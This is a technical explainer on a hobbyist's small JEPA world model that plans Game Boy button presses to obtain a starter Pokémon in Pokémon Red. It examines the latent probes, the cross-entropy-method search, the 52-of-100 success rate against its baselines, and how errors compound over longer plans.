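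The test compares different recordings at the same step, not frames within one recording, so consecutive screens can have similar latents without any penalty. In the block-pushing task, the path from one latent to the next became straighter during training, although no part of the loss rewarded this. It is an open question whether this also happens in *Pokémon Red*, where a single button press can replace half the screen.

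### What the latents contain

The browser demonstration *latent-lab* compares two small world models trained on a version of the two-room task, one with SIGReg and one with the SIGReg weight set to zero. With SIGReg, the latents had a standard deviation of 1.16, and a planner reached the goal in 97 per cent of 100 attempts. Without it, the standard deviation was 0.001, and the planner reached the goal in 44 per cent of attempts.

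The collapsed model may have sometimes succeeded because its spread was 0.001 rather than zero, and the tiny differences that remained still held some information about the dot's position. The planner picks the plan that ends closest to the goal, and shrinking all the distances by the same factor would not change which plan that is. Some of the goals may also have been easy to reach by accident. The published results do not include a planner that moves at random, which would have shown how many.

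Random numbers are spread out too, so researchers use probes to test whether latents are useful. After training, they freeze the encoder and train a separate, simple model to read a known quantity, such as an object's position, from the latent. A linear probe can only multiply the 192 numbers by fixed weights and add them up, so it succeeds only if the quantity is easy to read. A nonlinear probe, which is a small network, can also read information encoded in more complicated ways. In *latent-lab*, a linear probe accounted for 99.97 per cent of the variation in the dot's position.

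Maes and colleagues probed LeWM on more demanding tasks. The table shows the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Task | Quantity | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-pushing | Position of the dot that pushes | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Block-pushing | Position of the block | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Block-pushing | Angle of the block | 0.902 | 0.990 |
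| Robot arm | Position of the cube | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Robot arm | Horizontal rotation of the cube | 0.062 | 0.164 |
| Robot arm | Horizontal rotation of the gripper | 0.124 | 0.213 |

The training data had no position labels, but the latents encode positions very accurately. They also encode the angle of the block, which matters for pushing it into place. They contain almost no information about the cube's rotation. DINO-WM's large pretrained encoder also captured the cube's rotation poorly (0.304 with a nonlinear probe), but it captured the gripper's rotation well (0.917). The gripper's rotation was therefore visible in the images, and LeWM's encoder did not keep it.

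In another experiment, Maes and colleagues altered recordings halfway through, either by suddenly moving objects to a random place or by changing an object's colour, and measured the model's prediction error. The sudden moves caused a clear spike in error in all three tasks. The colour changes had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A network that mainly tracks where things are suits both moving blocks around and walking across Oak's laboratory.

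The cursor in a yes/no box is tiny, but its position determines what pressing A does, so a latent that includes the position allows a better prediction of the next screen. Training therefore favors keeping it, but how strongly depends on how often the recordings show the cursor on "no", which is probably rarely.

A probe could test whether the encoder in stmonty's model keeps the position of the menu cursor. The labels would be easy to get, because the emulator can read the game's memory, which stores the positions of the character and the cursor as plain numbers. If a linear probe could read the cursor's position reliably, that would show that the encoder keeps it. If even a nonlinear probe failed, that would suggest the encoder discards it. Tom's Hardware mentions no such test.

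Good latents also don't guarantee good planning. In the two-room task, LeWM's latents gave the dot's position as accurately as PLDM's, but PLDM planned better. Maes and colleagues conclude that something else must be the cause, such as the predictor or the planning procedure.

### Why one gaming card is enough

stmonty's RTX 3080 Ti has 12 gigabytes of memory, and the network needs very little of it. Besides the 4 bytes for each parameter, training needs another 4 for the correction to it. A common optimiser such as AdamW, the procedure that applies the corrections, keeps two running averages per parameter, for 8 more bytes. At 16 bytes each, 12.5 million parameters come to about 200 megabytes.

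The recordings also need little memory. At one byte per pixel, 42,382 screens of 160 by 144 pixels fill just under one gigabyte, so they could all stay in the card's memory during training. They would take up about 25 gigabytes if they were all enlarged to 224 by 224 in colour and stored as 4-byte numbers, but a program can avoid this by converting each batch only when it needs it.

Most of the memory goes to intermediate results, which the program has to keep until it has worked out the corrections. The amount needed depends much more on the number of patches than on the number of parameters. A LeWM batch has 128 pieces of four frames, or 512 images, and each image has 257 lists of 192 numbers. If each encoder layer stores about 16 values for each of those numbers, at 2 bytes per value, twelve layers need nearly 10 gigabytes, which would only just fit on stmonty's card. Game Boy screens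 at their original size, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, would have 91 lists each, and the total would fall to about 3.5 gigabytes. These are rough estimates, since the Tom's Hardware report doesn't include stmonty's patch and batch sizes.

Smaller batches also save memory, but they weaken SIGReg because its penalty for total collapse is proportional to the batch size. With batches of 16 pieces, a collapsed network would have a total loss of about 0.65. A network with healthy latents that has not yet learned to predict has a loss of 1.1, so collapsing early in training would lower the loss.

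Tom's Hardware does not give the training time, but a rough count of the operations suggests it could be short. Training on one image of 224 by 224 pixels takes roughly ten billion operations, so a full pass through nearly 40,000 four-frame pieces would take about 1,600 trillion. The card can in theory perform about 34 trillion operations per second, and at a third of that speed one pass would take two to three minutes. Maes and colleagues trained for ten passes, which would take stmonty's card less than half an hour. Loading data, testing and failed experiments would add to this, and a hobbyist might well train for longer.

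Even cheaper hardware can train a model of this kind. *latent-lab* trained its two-room models, which have about a million parameters each, on a GTX 1650, an entry-level card from 2019. Training used at most 0.41 gigabytes of the card's memory.

The encoder accounts for nearly all of the computation in training, although the predictor has more parameters. For each piece of four frames, the encoder processes 1,028 lists and the predictor only three. In planning, the predictor accounts for most of the computation, because the encoder runs only on the current screen and the goal.

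## How the program chooses its button presses

Because training involves no goal, the user supplies one as a picture when planning begins, and the planner prefers plans whose predicted endings come close to its latent, g. By LeWM's measure, the cost of a plan of 14 presses is

cost = ‖ẑ₁₄ − g‖²

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared differences between the two latents. Suppose again that a latent had only three numbers, and the goal were (1.0, 0.2, −0.5). A plan whose rollout ends at (0.8, 0.1, −0.5) has a cost of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.05. One that ends at (−0.4, 0.2, 0.3) has a cost of 1.96 + 0 + 0.64 = 2.60, so the first plan is better. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) applies the same measure to a much larger encoder, which produces 327,680 numbers per picture. It averages the squared differences instead of summing them,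 which changes the size of the costs but not the ranking of the plans.

The program scores each plan only by its last latent, so a plan that reaches the goal too early can score badly. For example, if the tenth press gets the Pokémon and the last four accept the offer of a nickname and start typing one, the rollout ends on a screen full of letters. The player has a starter by then, but that screen looks nothing like a picture of the game announcing the new Pokémon.

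The choice of goal picture matters because a picture showing Squirtle's name would favour plans that take Squirtle. A program could accept any of the three starters by storing a goal picture for each and using the distance to the nearest. Tom's Hardware does not report which screen stmonty used, or whether the project kept LeWM's squared distance. The article says only that goals come in at the planning stage and that the design follows the LeWM paper, so the project probably uses a goal latent. The model picked Squirtle in its first successful attempt, but that may only be because the character in the save state was standing in front of Squirtle's ball.

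### The search, round by round

With eight buttons and 14 presses, there are 8¹⁴ possible plans, or about 4.4 trillion. At a million plans a second, checking them all would take about 51 days. Leaving out Start and Select would reduce the number to 78 billion, still far too many to check before every attempt.

Tom's Hardware describes a search that samples 512 plans in each round and keeps the best 64. This matches the cross-entropy method (CEM), which LeWM also uses. For a game with buttons, the method works as follows:

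1. Give every button the same probability, one in eight, at each of the 14 positions in the plan.
2. Draw 512 plans at random from these probabilities.
3. Roll out each plan in the world model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 64 plans with the lowest costs, known as the elites.
5. At each position, set each button's new probability to its share among the elites.
6. Go back to step 2. After several rounds, stop and run the final plan in the emulator.

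The article doesn't give the number of rounds or the exact rule for updating the probabilities, so steps 1 and 5 describe the usual form of the method.

In the first round, A has a probability of 0.125 at the first position, so about 64 of the 512 plans start with A. Suppose that 40 of the 64 elites start with A. Plans that start with A then did much better than the rest, since 40 of about 64 became elites, compared with 24 of the other 448 or so. The update raises the probability of A at the first position to 40 / 64 = 0.625, so about 320 of the next 512 plans will start with A.

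If the probability of A rose to 0.625 at all 14 positions, the chance of drawing a plan of all A presses would rise from one in 4.4 trillion to about one in 720. A second round of 512 plans would then have about an even chance of containing that plan. This is how the search can find a good plan among trillions by evaluating only a few thousand.

One weakness of the method is that it treats the 14 positions separately. Suppose the character stands between two balls, and half of the elites walk left twice while the other half walk right twice. After the update, left and right each have a probability of one half at both positions, so half of the new plans take one step each way and return the character to where it started. Later rounds usually settle on one side by chance. Maes and colleagues also point out that CEM may settle on a plan that is not the best one, and becomes harder to use as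 the number of possible actions grows.

CEM would return a plan even if the network's predictions had nothing to do with the game. Each button would then appear at a given position in about eight of the 64 elites, but by chance some would appear in 11 and others in five. The next round would start from these uneven probabilities, and after enough rounds the search would settle on a single plan no better than a random one. So the search settling on a plan is no evidence that the plan is good.

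### Buttons have no in-between

All four of LeWM's test tasks use continuous actions, so Maes and colleagues could use a different version of CEM. Each round, their version draws the numbers in 300 plans from bell curves and selects 30 elites. It then moves each bell curve to the elites' average and adjusts its width to match their spread. After 30 rounds for block-pushing or 10 for the other tasks, the final averages become the plan.

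If one good plan pushes the block at 10 degrees and another at 20, the average, 15 degrees, will probably work too. Buttons can't be averaged because there is nothing halfway between A and B, so a program that plans button presses has to keep a separate probability for each button. When it finishes planning, it can take the most likely button at each position in the plan or the best complete plan it has seen. Tom's Hardware does not report which option stmonty chose.

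*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) gives a full recipe of this kind for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that a program steers by choosing from a few fixed engine commands. The search plans 25 steps ahead and runs for four rounds. Each round draws 384 plans and keeps 48, or one in eight, as in stmonty's project. The search method is the same, except that it scores plans by predicted reward instead of distance to a picture.

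That recipe also uses smoothing, which moves the probabilities only part of the way towards the elites' shares, with a smoothing factor of 0.7. Without it, a button missing from all 64 elites at some position drops to a probability of zero there and can never be chosen again, even if it turns out to be the right one once the earlier presses have improved. With smoothing, A would move 70 per cent of the way from 0.125 to 0.625, reaching 0.475. A button missing from the elites would keep a probability of 0.0375, enough to appear at that position in about 19 of the next 512 plans.

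Buttons also rule out a simple alternative to CEM. When actions are continuous, a program can calculate how a small change in each one would affect the plan's score and adjust the plan step by step, much as training adjusts the network. Maes and colleagues tried three such methods on block-pushing, and the best succeeded 84 per cent of the time and the worst 26 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for CEM. A Game Boy button press cannot change by a small amount, so these methods would need a workaround, while CEM needs only a way to score complete plans.

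A harder problem is that changing one press can alter what all the later ones do. If a plan has B where the yes/no box needs A, every later press acts on a different screen. A wasted press early in the plan makes the later ones come one step too soon, so the press meant for the box happens before the box opens. CEM might learn that A is good at position six, but this is equivalent to learning that A is good when the box is open only if the first five presses always lead to the box.

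The starter scene largely avoids this problem because pressing A repeatedly works from stmonty's save state, whether the box appears at the fifth press or the sixth. The search only has to learn that A is good at nearly every position, which is much easier than finding 14 different presses in the right order.

### Running the plan blind or looking again

According to Tom's Hardware, the program runs the final plan in the emulator. The article mentions no replanning, so the program apparently makes all 14 presses without checking the result of each one. If a line of text takes longer to print than the network predicted and one press has no effect, the program would still make the remaining presses.

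The usual alternative is to replan. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, the program carries out only the first action of its plan, looks at the result and plans again. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* does the same with the lander. Each new plan starts from a real picture, so earlier prediction errors do not carry over.

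LeWM's tests are closer to blind play than the paper's general description suggests. Maes and colleagues write that the program runs the first K actions of a plan before it replans, but in their experiments it runs the whole plan first. Each plan has 25 actions, in five steps of five, and the program may take 50 actions in total. It can therefore replan once, whereas stmonty's program, as reported, never replans.

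Replanning would suit *Pokémon Red*, since the game mostly waits for the player and the software can pause the emulator for as long as the search takes. Replanning after every press would require 14 searches per attempt instead of one. It could also make the program delay indefinitely, because LeWM's cost depends only on how a plan ends. A plan that wanders for six presses and then takes the Pokémon can score as well as one that starts at once. After the first wandering press, the program could choose another 14-press plan that also begins by wandering, and repeat this after every press. Making each new plan one press shorter than the last would prevent this.

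### How well LeWM plans

To test planning, Maes and colleagues picked a starting point from a recording and used a picture from 25 timesteps later in the same recording as the goal. The program had 50 actions to reach the goal, which was always possible because 25 had been enough in the recording.

The fullest results are for block-pushing, with each model trained three times and tested on the same 50 pairs of start and goal. On average, LeWM reached the goal in 96 per cent of attempts, DINO-WM in 92 per cent and PLDM in 78 per cent. LeWM's lead over PLDM, the other model that trains its encoder from scratch, is substantial. It beat DINO-WM by an average of two attempts in 50, and also stayed ahead when DINO-WM received direct measurements of the moving dot's state as well as pictures.

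LeWM also beat both rivals on the two-jointed arm task, where *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) lists it at 86 per cent. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWM on the task with the robot arm and cube. Maes and colleagues suggest that this three-dimensional, visually richer scene makes it harder to train an encoder from scratch. Both rivals did better than LeWM on the two-room task.

Other researchers have since tested LeWM on the same tasks. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used 300 start-goal pairs for each task and distance. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) repeated the tests with seven random seeds and found an average success rate of 81.2 per cent across the four tasks. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt LeWM for the two-room task, for about six dollars per training run. *Aim Short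 to Reach Far* (2026) examined how the choice of test cases affects the score. The table gives success rates in per cent for goals about 25 steps away.

| Task | Original comparison | LeWM in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Block-pushing (Push-T) | LeWM 96, DINO-WM 92, PLDM 78 | You and colleagues: 91; *Aim Short to Reach Far*: 83 |
| Two-jointed arm (Reacher) | LeWM ahead of both | You and colleagues: 100; *Fast LeWorldModel*: 83 |
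| Robot arm and cube (OGBench-Cube) | DINO-WM slightly ahead of LeWM | *Aim Short to Reach Far*: 72 |
| Two rooms (Two-Room) | LeWM about 87, the others 97 to 100 | You and colleagues: about 90; Singh: 94 |

The scores depend heavily on which starts and goals the testers choose. In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, LeWM moved the cube to its goal in 32 per cent of attempts when test cases were chosen by the paper's own method, and in 72 per cent when they were chosen by LeWM's method. Allowing 50 actions, as in LeWM's tests, raised the 32 per cent only to 37. Block-pushing scores are therefore little help in predicting results in Oak's laboratory, where every attempt has the same start.

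LeWM's clearest advantage is speed. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and finishes a complete search in under a second. DINO-WM is slower because it describes each picture with about 200 times as many lists of numbers, and its predictor must process all of them at every step of every rollout. When Maes and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation, LeWM did much better on the block-pushing and cube tasks.

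stmonty's search should be fast as well. One round takes 512 × 14 = 7,168 predictions, and the graphics card can work on all 512 plans side by side. LeWM's longest search, with 300 plans of five steps over 30 rounds, takes 45,000 predictions. stmonty's would pass that number in its seventh round, so a search of ten rounds or so should take about a second on similar hardware.

### Why the easiest task gave LeWM trouble

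The two-room task looks like the simplest of the four, because the dot's position is the only information in the picture. LeWM's deficit there could be partly chance, since Singh's retrained model reached 47 of 50 goals and the released one reached 42 of the same 50, a difference too small to be conclusive. But *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) found the same weakness in a larger comparison, with 1,200 attempts per model at each of five computing budgets. At the first budget, DINO-WM succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts and LeWM in 91 per cent.

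Maes and colleagues tentatively blame the scene's low diversity. The dot's position varies in only two dimensions, while SIGReg pushes the latents to spread over 192. But their probes recovered the position accurately from the latents, which complicates this explanation.

You and colleagues found an explanation that fits the probes: the latents contain the dot's position, but the squared distance between two latents is a poor measure of how far the dot still has to travel. They computed the cost with the dot at points throughout the two rooms. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the cost rose consistently with distance (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect), but over the whole map the correlation was −0.17. Some regions far from the goal had a lower cost than their surroundings, and in every failed attempt the dot got stuck in one of them.

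Their explanation is that the latents lie on a curved surface, like a crumpled sheet of paper, so two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. To measure distance along the sheet, they encoded a sample of the training pictures, linked those that were among each other's 15 nearest neighbours, and used the length of the shortest chain between two points. For goals 75 steps away, this raised success from 27 to 95 per cent with the same encoder and predictor. The new measure also did better when the real simulator replaced the predictor, so bad predictions cannot be the whole reason for the failures. The old measure still did worse with four times as many candidate plans.

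SIGReg may also help explain why the ordinary cost is so uninformative far from the goal. If the latents matched SIGReg's target exactly, the squared distance between two unrelated screens would average 2 × 192 = 384, with a standard deviation of only about 39. Most screens unlike the goal would have nearly the same cost, whether they were five presses away or fifty. The two explanations may be connected. A flat sheet cannot look like a Gaussian cloud from every direction, so SIGReg could be crumpling the sheet.

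### Would Oak's laboratory cause the same trouble?

Oak's laboratory is also a low-diversity scene. The character's position is even simpler than the dot's in the two-room task, because the character stands still only on whole squares, while the dot can be anywhere. But the pictures vary more in the laboratory, because a page describing a Pokémon looks completely different from the room, while the dot always moves against the same background. It is therefore uncertain whether SIGReg had as much difficulty here.

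The problem with distance seems more likely to carry over to *Pokémon Red*, where similar-looking screens can be many presses apart. If the goal picture shows the laboratory with a text box announcing the new Pokémon, talking to the rival produces a similar screen, because it also opens a text box in the laboratory. A plan that ends there might score well without bringing the player any closer to getting a starter.

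The right route also passes through a screen that looks nothing like such a goal, because opening a ball replaces the view of the room with a description page. A plan that stalls on this page could end up with a higher cost than one that never touched the ball. CEM would then discard the more useful plan, and the next round would contain fewer plans that open a ball. The search can still succeed if enough of its early plans get past the page to the text that follows, and it helps that both A and B advance the text.

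To check whether this happens, a tester could encode every screen in a recording of a clean run and compute its distance to the goal latent. If the distance falls steadily as the run approaches the new Pokémon, it can guide the search, but if it jumps at the description page, the search has to get past that jump by luck. In that case, stmonty could try the cost function that You and colleagues propose, which needs only the recordings and the existing encoder, not a retrained network.

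## What happened in 100 attempts

The first plan that stmonty ran in the emulator failed, leaving the player without a Pokémon. According to Tom's Hardware, the developer guessed that this may have happened because small errors compound when the model predicts from its own predictions. After "some fine-tuning", the player got Squirtle on the next attempt.

In machine learning, "fine-tuning" means further training of an already trained network, but the article may be using it to mean any small adjustment. It doesn't specify, so stmonty may have changed the network's parameters, the recordings or a planner setting such as the goal picture. A fix to the planner alone would suggest that the network's predictions were already good enough.

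It is also unclear whether the change helped. The adjusted system failed in 48 of 100 attempts, so a single failure before the change is weak evidence that the old version was worse. If the success rate had been 52 per cent all along, a failure followed by a success would happen about a quarter of the time (0.48 × 0.52). To find out, stmonty would have had to run the old version 100 times as well.

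stmonty adjusted the system after seeing it fail from this save state, then measured the later score from the same one. Settings chosen because they work in one situation often do worse in others, so the system may score lower from other save states. This is why researchers usually set aside some test cases until they finish tuning.

### The three counts

After the Squirtle run, stmonty made 100 attempts with the trained network. For comparison, stmonty also ran the planner with an untrained network, whose parameters were random, and tried random button presses without the planner. The article doesn't give separate totals for these comparisons, so the table is based on an assumed 100 attempts for each.

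| What chose the presses | Attempts that got a starter | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the trained network | 52 of 100 | 42% to 62% |
| Planner with an untrained network | 1 of 100 | 0% to 5% |
| Random presses | 0 of 100 | 0% to 4% |

The interval is the range of true success rates that fit the count reasonably well. For 52 in 100, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the interval extends roughly two standard errors each way. This approximation is inaccurate near zero, so the other two intervals come from the exact binomial formula. For example, if the true rate were 3.6 per cent, all 100 attempts would fail about one time in 40, which is the usual cut-off for the upper end of the interval.

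Chance could easily explain the difference between 1 and 0 successes, but the difference between 52 and 1 is far too large for that. There were too few attempts to tell whether the trained planner succeeds slightly more or less than half the time.

All the attempts began from the same moment in the game, so the results probably varied because of the search, which starts from randomly drawn plans and can settle on a different one each time. The game itself probably didn't cause the variation, because an emulator normally gives the same result when it receives the same presses at the same moments from the same save state. A given plan should therefore work either every time or never. If so, the 52 per cent is the share of searches that ended on a working plan.

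Someone who only wanted a working sequence could search several times, try each plan in the emulator and reload after a failure. With five plans, at least one would work 97 per cent of the time. But this relies on the real game to check the plans, which a world model is meant to make unnecessary.

The interval also leaves out variation between training runs. All 100 attempts probably used one trained network, so they cannot show how much the score would change if stmonty trained it again from different random parameters. That variation can be large in *Pokémon Red*. In *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, Campese and Moschitti trained a JEPA encoder on recordings of the game, froze it, and then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on top. They compared one version with DreamerV3, a world-model method that trains everything together. The average scores were similar (4.48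 for their method and 4.19 for DreamerV3), but the standard deviation between training runs was 0.15 for their method and 0.80 for DreamerV3.

### What the two comparisons rule out

The random presses test whether the scene is easy enough to complete by luck. Suppose, as a simplification, that getting a Pokémon takes six useful presses: A to open the ball, A or B twice to get past the description, A at the yes/no box, and A or B twice more for the remaining text. Suppose also that an attempt fails if the character turns away or the Start menu opens before the ball does, or if the program presses B or down at the yes/no box. Fourteen random presses, with all eight buttons equally likely, would then succeed about 1.5 per cent of the time, so zero or one success in 100 attempts would be unsurprising.

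Running the planner with an untrained network tests whether search alone is enough. The planner still picks a plan, but its scores reflect no knowledge of the game. In LeWorldModel's design, the parameters through which a button affects the predictor start at zero. If stmonty kept that feature, the untrained network predicted the same ending for all 512 plans, and the planner had to choose among ties. The comparison would then amount to a second set of random presses, which would explain why its result is so close to the first set's.

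Neither comparison reveals what the trained network learned from the recordings, and from this save state it may not have needed to learn much.

### Pressing A repeatedly

As stmonty acknowledges, pressing A repeatedly works from this save. In a deterministic emulator it should work every time, so a one-line program that does this would succeed in all 100 attempts, compared with 52 for the trained planner.

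stmonty's aim was for the model to find a solution itself, which it did about half the time after training and almost never before. The trouble is that an easy solution makes the score a poor measure of how well the network understands the scene.

In the simplified scene above, a program that ignored the screen, pressing A half the time and otherwise picking one of the other seven buttons at random, would get a starter in about 47 per cent of attempts. If it pressed A 55 per cent of the time, it would get one in about 54 per cent. stmonty's result falls between the two. The program's figures depend on invented details of the scene, but they show how often a network could get a starter merely by associating A with progress.

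The network may well have learned more than this. A better comparison would be a blind program that presses each button as often as it appears in the planner's plans, but in a random order. If the planner clearly did better, the order of its presses must matter.

If the 52 successful plans consist almost entirely of A presses, they add little to what stmonty already knew about the save. If in some of them the player walks to another ball and takes a different Pokémon, the network must have predicted the effect of walking well enough to be useful. The article mentions Squirtle only for the first success and doesn't break down the other results.

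The 48 failures are in some ways more interesting, since a plan that works was available every time. There are at least three possible explanations, and the developer could separate them by giving the all-A plan to the model and comparing its cost with that of a plan that failed:

- If the all-A plan has the lower cost, the search missed it. More candidates or more rounds should help.
- If the failed plan has the lower cost, but its real ending is farther from the goal than the real ending of the all-A plan, the predictions were wrong.
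- If the failed plan has the lower cost and its real ending is also closer to the goal, the distance between latents is a bad guide.

The last case could happen if fourteen presses of A continue into the nickname screen, which could lead the planner to avoid the simplest plan that works.

### Tests that would say more

A few changes within the same laboratory would stop repeated presses of A from working. The table is based on the assumption that the saved game starts with the character in front of Squirtle's ball, the middle one of the three. That position would be consistent with the first success.

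| Test | What pressing A repeatedly does | What the plan needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the character facing away from the table | Never opens a ball | A turn towards the table before the first useful A |
| Ask for Charmander | Takes Squirtle | A step to the side and a turn back to the table |
| Ask for the yes/no box with the cursor on "no" | Accepts the Pokémon and moves on | A stop at the box and a press of down |

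Asking for a particular starter is probably the best of these tests, because it checks whether the plan depends on the goal. The tester would keep the save state the same and change only the goal picture. A planner that ignored the picture and always took Squirtle would be right for one goal in three. The cursor test requires finer detail, because the encoder has to preserve a difference of a few pixels.

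Refusing the Pokémon is a poor test of B because it leaves the character in front of the table, where the attempt began. A plan that does nothing would match the goal picture equally well.

A network trained with shuffled button labels would be a stronger control than an untrained one. stmonty could train it on the same recordings, with the button presses randomly reassigned among the examples. It would train on the same laboratory screens but could not learn what the buttons do. If plans made with it almost never got a starter, the original network's success would have to come from having learned what the buttons do.

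Tom's Hardware doesn't report any of these tests. stmonty's possible extension would add a walk to the professor at the beginning. This would give the task a new starting point, and pressing A repeatedly would not be enough to complete it.

Varying the starting point matters even when there is no easy solution, because 100 attempts from one save are 100 searches on the same problem. In the block-pushing test of Maes and colleagues, each of the 50 attempts had its own start and goal, so the score is better evidence of how a model handles varied situations, although all of the situations were of a kind included in its training data.

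Campese and Moschitti tested on 48 starting states that had not appeared in training. Their frozen JEPA encoder, which received the console's memory as well as the screen, earned two to eight times as much reward as the alternatives. One of these was an encoder with random parameters, much like stmonty's untrained control. They also found that variety in the recordings mattered more than skill, with mostly random play from diverse starting states making better training data than a trained expert's play. stmonty's mixture of routes and wandering has some of that variety, but every run begins at the same moment in the same room.

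*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) is an even broader benchmark, with 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, including navigation, combat and talking to characters. Programs see only the screen and can use only the buttons. Five games are for training and the other five, one from each of the same series, are only for testing, so a program that memorised one room would score close to zero.

### What "play" means in the headline

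The Tom's Hardware headline puts "play" in quotation marks, but the article's first sentence drops them and describes a model trained "to play Pokémon Red". The article calls the outcome modest. The test by stmonty measured how often a plan of 14 presses got a starter Pokémon from one save state, in a scene where a single button is enough.

Other researchers have used similar words for much longer stretches of the game. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that gets through the first several hours, including a maze-like cave and the first gym leader. They describe the challenge as tens of thousands of steps long.

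## Why longer plans are harder

stmonty's possible extension, with a walk to Professor Oak and his dialogue before the choice of a Pokémon, takes more presses, and some of them have to be directions. "I suspect that difficulty scales exponentially with plan length," the developer said, according to Tom's Hardware. stmonty also doubted that a larger network could finish the game: "I don't think simply making my current model bigger would get us there."

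### What 52 per cent implies for a longer plan

In the simplest version of exponential difficulty, every press has the same chance p of going right, whatever came before it, and one wrong press ruins the plan. A plan of n presses then succeeds with probability pⁿ. stmonty's planner succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts with 14 presses, so

p = 0.52^(1/14) ≈ 0.954

| Presses in the plan | Chance of success at 95.4% per press |
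|---|---|
| 14 | 52% |
| 28 | 27% |
| 56 | 7% |
| 140 | 0.14% |

The figure for 140 presses in the last row is very rough. The 95% interval for 14 presses is 42 to 62 per cent, which corresponds to a range of 0.02 to 0.8 per cent for 140 presses.

The assumption behind the table is also doubtful. Many wrong presses do no harm in this scene. If only three of the 14 presses mattered, each of those three would be right about 80 per cent of the time, and another page of dialogue would barely lower the plan's chance of success. Mistakes also share causes, so a network that is wrong about B at the yes/no box is wrong about it in every plan.

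The table is probably too optimistic, because later presses rely on predictions made from earlier predictions and so are likely to be less reliable. If the risk of a mistake rose in proportion to a press's position in the plan, the same 52 per cent at 14 presses would mean about 7 per cent at 28, not 27 per cent.

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) tested how often LeWorldModel (LeWM) reached the goal in a block-pushing task as the goal was moved farther away. Success was 94.0 per cent at 25 steps, 52.7 per cent at 50 and 18.0 per cent at 75. If the risk of failure per step had been constant, success would have fallen only to 88 per cent at 50 steps and 83 per cent at 75. In a task with a robot arm and cube, however, success held fairly steady as the distance grew.

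Replanning can make a long task much more likely to succeed. Suppose a task of 140 presses divides into ten stages of 14, each with its own goal picture, and the program checks the real screen after every stage. Suppose also that the character can try again after a failure, that each try has an independent 52 per cent chance of success, and that the program allows five tries per stage. All ten stages would then succeed in about 77 per cent of attempts, using fewer than 20 searches on average. A single plan for all 140 presses, carried out without checking the screen, would succeed in 0.14 per cent. Retrying works in Oak's laboratory, where refusing a Pokémon just leaves the character at the table. It would work less well in a battle, where a bad choice can reduce a Pokémon's health.

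But somebody has to supply the stages, and the program must be able to recognise when a stage has failed. LeWM already replans in Caselli and colleagues' test, but its success still falls to 18 per cent because it aims for the distant goal throughout.

### Errors that compound

stmonty's guess about the first failed plan was that small errors had compounded. How fast they do so depends on what each prediction does to the error already in its input. If eₙ is the error after n steps, ε is the new error that each step adds, and each step multiplies the old error by L, then

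eₙ₊₁ = L × eₙ + ε

| Effect of a step on the existing error | After 14 steps | After 28 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by a fifth (L = 0.8) | 4.8ε | 5.0ε |
| Leaves it unchanged (L = 1) | 14ε | 28ε |
| Enlarges it by a fifth (L = 1.2) | 59ε | 819ε |

Only the last row is exponential. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a theoretical bound that resembles the middle row. In that bound, the gap between the predicted reward and the reward in the real environment grows linearly with rollout length and with the error per step.

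In *Pokémon Red*, prediction errors could either be corrected or carry through the rest of a rollout. The character always comes to rest on a whole square, so a slightly wrong latent may still be closest to the one for the right square, and the predictor could learn to correct it. But if the network predicts that the yes/no box has closed when it is still open, the error is large, and the rollout predicts the effect of every later button press from the wrong screen.

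*Probing LeWM* (anthonyprinaldi, 2026) puts LeWM's effective planning range at around five steps. It compared predicted latents with real ones and found that their cosine distance, which is 0 for latents pointing the same way and 1 for unrelated ones, levelled off at about 0.8 by the tenth step. Knowing the real actions improved the predictions by 30 to 40 per cent over the first few steps. After about ten steps, every action sequence led to nearly the same predicted future, so a planner could not choose between them.

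stmonty's plans are almost three times that long, if one press is one step, yet they did far better than plans from an untrained network. A slow game with few moving parts may simply be easier to predict.

The range also varies between tasks and models. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a LeWM-style model's predictions stayed reasonably close to recordings of robot tasks for about 50 environment steps, then deviated badly in several tasks. The predictions of a model trained on its own rollouts stayed closer, and those of a model trained with a mixture of methods called Hierarchical Forcing stayed closest.

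The obvious remedy is to train the predictor on rollouts. In ordinary training, it receives latents of real screens, but in planning it receives its own output, which it wasn't trained on. Rollout training feeds that output back in for several steps and penalises the error at each step. *lepong*, a world model of about 13 million parameters for a small arcade game, has versions trained on rollouts of one, three and five steps.

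Training on multi-step rollouts does not always help. When *Fast LeWorldModel* (June 2026) added a multi-step rollout loss to ordinary LeWM, average success on LeWM's four tasks fell from 85.8 to 79.0 per cent. Success fell most on the cube task, from 74 to 58 per cent, and rose slightly on the two-room task. Later predictions depend on earlier ones, which may make the extra training signal hard to use.

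*Fast LeWorldModel* instead predicts each future latent directly from the real starting screen. One network summarises the combined effect of the first k actions in a plan, and a second uses that summary and the starting screen's latent to predict the latent after those actions. The model does this for every k from one to five at once, so the fifth prediction does not depend on the fourth. Training compares each prediction with the latent of the real screen at that step.

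| Version | Average success on LeWM's four tasks |
|---|---|
| LeWM | 85.8% |
| LeWM with a loss over multi-step rollouts | 79.0% |
| LeWM with one prediction for 25 actions | 71.0% |
| Fast LeWorldModel, trained only on the final screen | 84.5% |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 90.5% |
| Fast LeWorldModel with a consistency check | 92.0% |

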